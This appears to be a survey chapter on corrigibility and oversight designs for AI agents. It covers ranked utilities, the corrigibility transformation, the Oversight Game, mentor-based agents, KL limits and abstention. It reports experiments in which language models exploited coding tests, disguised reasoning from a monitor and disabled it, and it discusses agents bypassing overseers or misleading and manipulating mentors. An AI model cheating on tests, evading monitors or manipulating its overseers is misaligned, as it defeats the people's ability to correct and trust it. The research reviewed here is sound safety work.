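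In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. They cheated about 92% of the time, and the monitor, another language model, caught 99.9% of those cases. It only had to recognise cheating in reasoning that it could read, not solve the tasks itself. The models appeared to be trying to disguise their reasoning in about 16% of cases, but the same monitor made that judgement, so the figure might leave out disguises good enough to fool it.

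These results do not show how well people would do. They also omit how often the monitor would stop honest work, which a 99.9% detection rate does not measure. That number matters most to a confident agent, because wrongful vetoes lead such an agent to bypass its overseer. An ordinary experiment also could not establish the reliability that the agent would require after 15 observations. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer errs less than once in 560,000 decisions, researchers would have to watch her make about 1.7 million decisions without a mistake.

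### Ranked utilities

Some designs give the agent a reason to accept control that does not depend on its opinion of the overseer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five utilities. These reward the agent, in order of priority, for waiting for the overseer, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that remove future options, and doing its task. The design adds them with weights so unequal that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

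The agent scores +1 on the first utility if it waits, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. Suppose the task in the chemical plant is worth between −20 and +20, and the weights are 83, 50, 42, 41 and 1. By waiting instead of acting, the agent gains 2 × 83 = 166 on the first utility and loses at most 84 on truthfulness, 41 on side effects and 40 on the task, or 165 in total. It therefore always waits, whatever it believes about the pressure or the supervisor. Nayebi points out that this removes the reversals in Garber and colleagues' game, and that the agent waits for irrational overseers too.

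This design assumes that the designer can specify or train the five utilities accurately. If the agent learns them with some error, its chance of misbehaving in a single decision is at most proportional to that error. The guarantee for many decisions is weaker. Its proof requires a condition that the designer can meet by adjusting the weights only if the discount factor γ is below one half, or a horizon of less than two steps. For agents that look further ahead, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

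The overseer's competence no longer affects whether the agent waits, so her mistakes affect the outcome directly. Nayebi proves that waiting is not harmful on average if being switched off is not harmful on average and the overseer is "vigilant". A vigilant overseer vetoes an action whenever she should expect, given what she knows, that it would be worse than switching the agent off. She can meet this condition while knowing less than the agent. She can also meet it by vetoing everything, but then the agent achieves nothing. In Nayebi's example of an overseer who isn't vigilant, she allows an action worth −2 when switching the agent off would have been worth −1.

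The plant supervisor in the last section misread a display and got 80% of her decisions wrong. An agent in the ordinary off-switch game would bypass her and expect to gain 4, whereas Nayebi's agent waits for her and gets −1.6 on average. Even with this supervisor, waiting might be the better choice if the agent's own estimates were badly wrong.

The agent also still has some influence over her decision. Among the truthful messages with the smallest side effects, it picks the one with the best expected result for its task, given how she is likely to respond. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. If the task reward is wrong, a less informed overseer could therefore approve a harmful action based on statements that are all true.

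### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method starts from almost any goal and changes how the agent is rewarded, so that it has no reason to resist correction. "Corrigible" here means that the agent does not try to avoid changes to its goal, including shutdown, that people request through designated channels. The method has three parts:

1. The agent gains the ability to refuse any such request at no cost.
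2. For each action, it receives a reward equal to its own prediction of how well the original goal would go if it took that action and refused all requests. It receives this reward when it chooses the action, and cares only about the immediate reward.
3. It receives a small bonus for accepting requests.

Suppose the plant agent predicts that raising the pressure would be worth 4 if it refused any order to stop. Disabling the stop button first would cause a delay that lowers the value to 3.9. With a bonus of 0.01, the agent scores 4.01 for raising the pressure and accepting orders, 4 for raising it and refusing them, and at most 3.91 for disabling the button. It therefore raises the pressure and stops if the supervisor tells it to, regardless of her competence.

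The method assumes that people can set up designated channels, that refusing carries no penalty, and that interfering with the channels always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The original goal must not include the agent's persistence as an end in itself. The agent must also be short-sighted in the intended way, although it can make predictions about the distant future.

In Hudson's coding experiment, models that could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time when they had the ordinary goal of passing the tests. When they were told to pursue the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But they still cheated 92% of the time. The transformation preserves the original goal, including its faults, so the monitor still had to catch the cheating.

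An incompetent overseer can shut down a useful agent or give it a worse goal, because this agent accepts a mistaken order as readily as a sensible one. She can also fail to intervene in time, which matters because this agent, unlike Nayebi's, does not wait for approval before it acts. If the plant supervisor notices nothing, the pressure goes up and the chance of harm is the full 20%. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone requests a change, and that it may block a shutdown as an unintended side effect.

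### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati's agent learns from experience when to ask. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses either to carry it out ("play") or to ask, and the human simultaneously chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the agent's wish for autonomy does not hurt the human. It assumes that the two are playing a *potential game*, which means that whenever either player changes policy, a single shared function changes by exactly as much as that player's own value. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the shared function therefore rises by the same amount. The human's value changes by that amount plus a separate term that depends on the agent's policy. Overman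 and Bayati assume that this term does not fall when the agent asks less, meaning that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked, so the agent's gain cannot leave the human worse off.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. In the experiments, this reward includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then holds trivially, since anything that benefits one player benefits the other equally. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 4 units in total.

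In one experiment, the human had very little skill at the task. An agent had learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then placed lava on it. When the human intervened, the system picked a random move that did not lead into the lava, so the human had to recognise danger but did not need to know the way. Both the human and the agent were simulated. At first the agent entered the lava in about 15% of runs, but this fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. By the end, interventions had fallen from about half of steps to 28%, and the agent still reached its goal.

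Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human. They used 114 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock, and kept another 30 for testing. At risky points, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. These rates measure how well the two learned *when* to use oversight, but not how well the human judged the proposals, because Overman and Bayati built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe next step.

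If oversight sometimes fails, the overseer's competence matters again. In the lava experiment, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.2 for asking and overseeing together. For a single step, oversight is therefore worthwhile if the chance of danger, multiplied by the share of dangers the human would avert, is above 0.4%. A human who averts only 1% of dangers is worth asking when danger is certain, but if the chance of danger is 1%, she has to avert more than 40% of them, or the pair will learn to stop using oversight.

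The designers also have to specify in advance which actions are unsafe in each state. If they leave out a dangerous action, taking it brings no penalty, and neither player has a reason to intervene. The theorem still holds, because the shared reward does not count the harm as a loss to the human.

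## Mentors for agents more capable than themselves

An overseer has to judge what the agent proposes, which gets harder as the agent becomes able to do more things that she cannot. A mentor only has to do her own job, and an operator who has run a chemical plant safely for twenty years can keep doing so however capable the agent is. This is the best argument for the mentor designs. Problems arise when the agent does things the operator would never have done and then queries her about the result.

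### Dangers too complicated to stumble into

People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are so complicated, which is why Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on people to step in. Suppose that one sequence of 20 valve settings, with ten options for each, ruptures a pipe, and that each setting looks harmless by itself. An overseer who checks the settings one at a time would allow all 20. A mentor who chose settings at random, without knowing that the sequence was dangerous, would complete it only about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

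Chance does not protect the agent in the same way, because the agent may search for unusual sequences that yield high reward, so it has to rely on its pessimism. Listing the 20 settings takes about 66 bits, so by the usual convention the world-model in which this sequence ends all reward starts with about 10⁻²⁰ of the true model's weight. For the precedent theorem to give 99% assurance that the agent will not complete the sequence, 1 − β must be below 10⁻²². The dangers that a mentor avoids most reliably can therefore require the most pessimism from the agent. The exception is a danger that a short program can recognise in general terms, for instance by calculating that the pipe is about to rupture.

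### A reactor the mentor does not understand

In an online discussion, a commenter asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that a mentor avoids every catastrophic action and sometimes takes an optimal one, since the mentor would need to understand much of the agent's decision-making, including its model of the world. Kosoy agreed that people might act sanely on their own but not when they share control with an agent. Even if the agent behaved exactly like the mentor, the mentor could not see its reasoning. If the agent queried the mentor halfway through a plan, the mentor would not know the plan and could not continue it.

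Kosoy's answer was a "diary" in which the mentor records her reasoning as fully as she can. The agent learns to act as she would, so it keeps the diary too, and she can read its reasoning when she takes over. The diary counts as part of the environment, and the designer could build in the rules for using it and the assumption that writing in it has no side effects. Kosoy described the result as an agent that emulates the mentor at her best, but offered no formal analysis.

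The commenter replied that this solved only part of the problem, because the agent also changes the world around the mentor. If the agent is building a nuclear reactor and the mentor does not know how reactors work, she may not act sanely when she has to take over. The agent could write the plan in the diary first, but the commenter considered this essentially the same as transparency, which means making the agent's reasoning visible to people. Kosoy did not mind the comparison, but found it interesting that designers would not have to add transparency by a separate technique. A mentor would not build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so an agent that takes only actions she might take would not do so either.

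Rohin Shah put a similar case to Kosoy. An agent that wants paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the mentor does not realise it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy again expected the diary to help, because the agent would have to write an explanation that the mentor understood and found convincing. Shah asked whether this was any safer than having a person review all of the agent's actions. Kosoy said the existing version more or less provided such a review with less human effort, though the review would be conservative.

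With the diary, the mentor therefore loses part of her advantage, because she now has to read an explanation and decide whether it justifies the next step, much as an overseer would. She has some protection, since the explanation must be one she could have written. But this requirement rules out fewer explanations than it seems to, because Kosoy's agent checks only whether she might take each individual step. If an explanation has 100 sentences and she would write each one with a probability of 10% given the ones before it, she would produce the whole text on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, yet the agent can write all of it.

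The agent could use the same freedom to mislead her. Kosoy acknowledged that it might write down every argument she could think of for a position and none against it. Kosoy hoped to strengthen the diary with ideas from debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

### How far above the mentor an agent can go

An agent that behaves much like its mentor rarely puts her in a situation she does not understand, but it also achieves little that she could not. The designs differ in how far they allow the agent to surpass her.

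| Design | What the theorem guarantees | Room above the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, sane mentor | Close to the best possible policy | Large, if she sometimes takes the best action in every state |
| Cohen and Hutter | At least the mentor's level in the long run | Possible, but proved only in a toy example |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Close to the level of the best mentor, on average over time | Possible where the expected gain outweighs the risk |
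| Plaut and colleagues | Slightly below the mentor's level | Practically none, because the agent does not use rewards |

Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor by the most because it can combine good steps that the mentor takes only occasionally. A mentor who gets each of 30 steps right one time in five will almost never finish the job, but the agent may learn to finish it almost every time. The theorem does not apply if the mentor would never take one of the right steps.

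An agent that imitates the mentor should, like Cohen and Hutter's agent, reach her level and query her less and less. Cohen and Hutter argue that theirs is preferable because it will plausibly do much better than some mentors, though they can prove this only for the mentor who tosses a coin. The only stronger guarantee researchers had found for fully general environments was asymptotic optimality, which rules out safe behaviour.

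Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with no pessimism should outperform people at most tasks, because it is close to optimal by design and people are not. Unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a human mentor. To estimate how much better, they suggest asking how often people overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. They hesitantly answer "very often", and an agent with β = 0.99 could be expected to exploit such patterns.

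Safety may require a β far above 0.99, but if a pattern keeps recurring, the agent may not need many more observations to reach that threshold. Suppose a pump fails after a certain vibration 90% of the time, and the only rival hypothesis puts the figure at 50%. Starting from even odds, the agent needs to observe about 12 vibrations on average to become 99% sure of the pattern, and about 50 to become 99.999999% sure.

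Some patterns, however, appear only when someone tries something new. If nobody ever runs the plant at medium pressure, two world-models that differ only about medium pressure will always predict the same observations, so their relative weights will never change. The agent can therefore exploit what the mentor has overlooked in familiar conditions, but it may never learn what happens in unfamiliar ones.

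### Tasks the mentor cannot do alone

Kosoy wants agents that can far surpass their mentors because an advanced AI whose goals match people's may have to stop other AIs whose goals do not. People cannot do this on their own, so they cannot demonstrate it either. Kosoy's work on catastrophe mitigation therefore requires full sanity only after someone has averted the danger.

Kosoy considers the remaining requirement reasonably realistic. Roughly, the agent must be able to rearrange the world in a way that the mentor would endorse and that does not destroy much value. Afterwards, there must be no looming catastrophe that the agent could prevent and the mentor could not. The rearrangement could even involve creating other agents and destroying the original one. The original agent's actions would then have no effect, so every action would count as optimal and the mentor would trivially be sane.

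But getting there requires the mentor to have at least a small chance of taking the right step whenever the agent might query her during the danger. If the plan is to build new agents, this includes steps in building machines she may not understand. The reactor objection then applies to the tasks people would most want the agent to do.

### The price of staying close to a human

In 2024, developers were training the leading language models by the method that Cohen and colleagues criticise, which keeps a reward-seeking agent close to a model that imitates people. The usual measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average amount of evidence, measured here in nats, that an observer would collect that the agent, and not the imitator, was choosing the actions. If the imitator would do something with probability p, an agent that is certain to do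 it uses ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats over the agent's whole lifetime allows behaviour that the imitator would show once in 22,000 lifetimes, and a limit of 20 nats allows behaviour it would show once in 485 million.

Like Kosoy's proposed limit, such a budget restricts skill as well as harm. If the imitator is a perfect copy of a mentor who takes the best action half the time, an agent that always takes that action uses 0.69 nats per step, so a budget of 20 nats runs out after about 29 steps. An agent that takes it 60% of the time uses 0.02 nats per step, so the same budget lasts about 1,000 steps.

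A real imitator is not a perfect copy, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this can make the limit ineffective against harm. For every hypothesis about the mentor, there is a variant in which she behaves the same way until some event happens for the first time, and from then on pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. No evidence can separate the two before the event, so a careful imitator has to give the variant some weight. After the event, the agent can adopt the variant's behaviour by using up a fixed amount of the limit once, which depends on how many extra bits the variant takes to describe. For 30 bits, the amount is at most about 21 nats, however long the agent then continues. The proof of the precedent theorem also relies on a hypothesis that nobody could refute, but there the hypothesis restrains the agent instead of freeing it to act.

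The measure of departure matters too. Total variation distance, another common choice, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any outcome. With a limit of 1%, an agent could give a probability of almost 1% to a catastrophe that the mentor would never cause. A finite KL budget at least prevents the agent from taking actions that the mentor would never take.

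In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the agent learned to get empty replies by saying nothing itself. It used most of its budget on switching to silence, and staying silent then used little more. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept responding with silence, yet agents with a budget of 10 nats moved a long way towards this. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to that of these agents 85% of the time, and to that of agents with 20 nats 89% of the time.

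Cohen and colleagues' remedy is the imitator that asks for help. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives. If three models put the probability of opening a valve at 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%, and no finite budget allows the agent to open it. With high probability, these estimates never exceed the mentor's true probabilities, so an agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the mentor. The limit on skill then applies as well. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such method could hold back superhuman intelligence, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

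If the models disagree too much, the agent may have no action it can take within its budget, and it should then query the mentor. The known result about these queries is that the sum of their cubed probabilities over all time is finite. This allows the query probability to fall like t^(−0.4), where t is the number of steps so far. The agent would then make about 6,600 queries in its first million steps and never stop entirely. Cohen and colleagues could not test this imitator because nobody had found a practical way to approximate it when they wrote.

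### Influence on the mentor

A capable agent might also get more reward by deceiving or manipulating the people who provide the reward. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the reward signal and the mentor's advice are no longer reliable in it. The 2017 essay on sane mentors extends its theorem to worlds with such states. The mentor must be sane only in uncorrupted states, where she must also never take an action that could lead to a corrupt one. The agent must be able to observe the true reward in uncorrupted states.

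The algorithm needs only a small change. In each hypothesis, the designer replaces the corrupt states with a single inescapable state in which the reward is always zero. For example, someone might interfere with an operator's brain so that she gives the agent the highest rating every day. Under a hypothesis in which this counts as corruption, the agent expects zero reward from then on, whatever ratings she gives. It therefore treats the interference as a trap and queries the operator before taking any step that might lead to it.

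According to MIRI's summary, under these assumptions the agent's reward and advice channels will never be tampered with, even by its own mentor. The same protection covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself. "Never" is slightly too strong, because the theorem only limits regret. If the best policy earns 0.8 per step and the agent's regret is 0.01, the agent could still corrupt its mentor at the start with a probability of up to 1.25%.

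Shah objected that the main difficulty is giving the agent the right hypotheses. If a certain kind of flattery doesn't count as corruption under any of its hypotheses, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Kosoy replied that any agent capable enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe needs sophisticated models of people anyway, so modeling the mentor doesn't make its task much harder. But an agent can predict how flattery will affect an operator without knowing whether the effect counts as corruption. It has to infer this from what the operator would never do, which assumes that she would never impair her own judgment. People sometimes do, and even the possibility that she might one day drink on shift violates the assumption.

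Influence can also be gradual. Kosoy agreed that it is an extreme simplification to model every state as either corrupt or not, and that real mentors avoid corruption only most of the time. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* treats corruption more generally for the earlier version, in which the agent cannot see its rewards. For the version with visible rewards, Kosoy hopes that limiting how far the agent departs from the mentor's policy would also cover slow changes in people's values.

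### Abstaining without a mentor

As the number of AI systems grows, it may become impractical to give each one a human supervisor. Liaw and Plaut (2025, presented at AISTATS 2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either follows a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

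Abstaining cannot replace everything a mentor does. In Kosoy's two-action example, an agent that always abstained would earn 0, but a single query to a competent mentor would reveal the rewarded action.

The agent therefore needs some knowledge to start from. Liaw and Plaut assume that its policy earns a positive reward in one fully familiar situation, and they measure how unfamiliar another situation is by its distance from that one. The reward for following the policy can change by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 1, the reward is at most 10 points lower at a distance of 10.

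Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. Suppose the chance of meeting a situation at a distance greater than d is 1/d, for any d above 1. Very distant situations are then common enough to make the average distance infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, an agent that always follows its policy on the first step has an infinite expected loss from that step alone. They also prove that caution is not always enough. If every situation is very far away, the agent cannot safely find out whether its policy works there, and no algorithm can make the average regret per step tend to zero. Regret is measured against an agent that always makes the better of the two choices.

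The algorithm abstains in every situation further away than ln T, where T is the number of steps (ln T is about 14 for a million steps). It divides the nearer situations into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that it does harm there. Abstaining doesn't reveal what the policy would have earned, so the agent never learns about situations beyond the limit. In the example with a 1/d chance, such situations make up about 7% of a million steps.

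The average regret per step tends to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but slowly. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret falls below 1 after about 24 million steps if distance has one dimension, and after about 10³⁹ steps if it has three. Until then the bound is uninformative, because an agent that always abstains has an average regret of at most 1.

The agent still makes mistakes while it learns. With a million steps and L = 1, it can lose up to about 14 points per mistake, a loss it can recover from over that time. A mistake that destroyed a plant would lose it up to a million points. Because the model limits how fast rewards change, such a mistake could happen only at a distance of about a million from familiar situations, so a fatal mistake in an almost familiar one cannot occur. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable at every horizon,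 and suggest studying traps next. The model also draws each situation independently of the agent's past actions, so the agent cannot change the world it works in.

People still need to be competent, but they need that competence before the agent starts work. Someone has to provide a policy that works in familiar situations, a measure of distance that puts dangerous situations far away, and a value for L. They also have to make sure that doing nothing is always safe. It may not be safe once the agent has started up a reactor, because someone may have to keep the cooling running.
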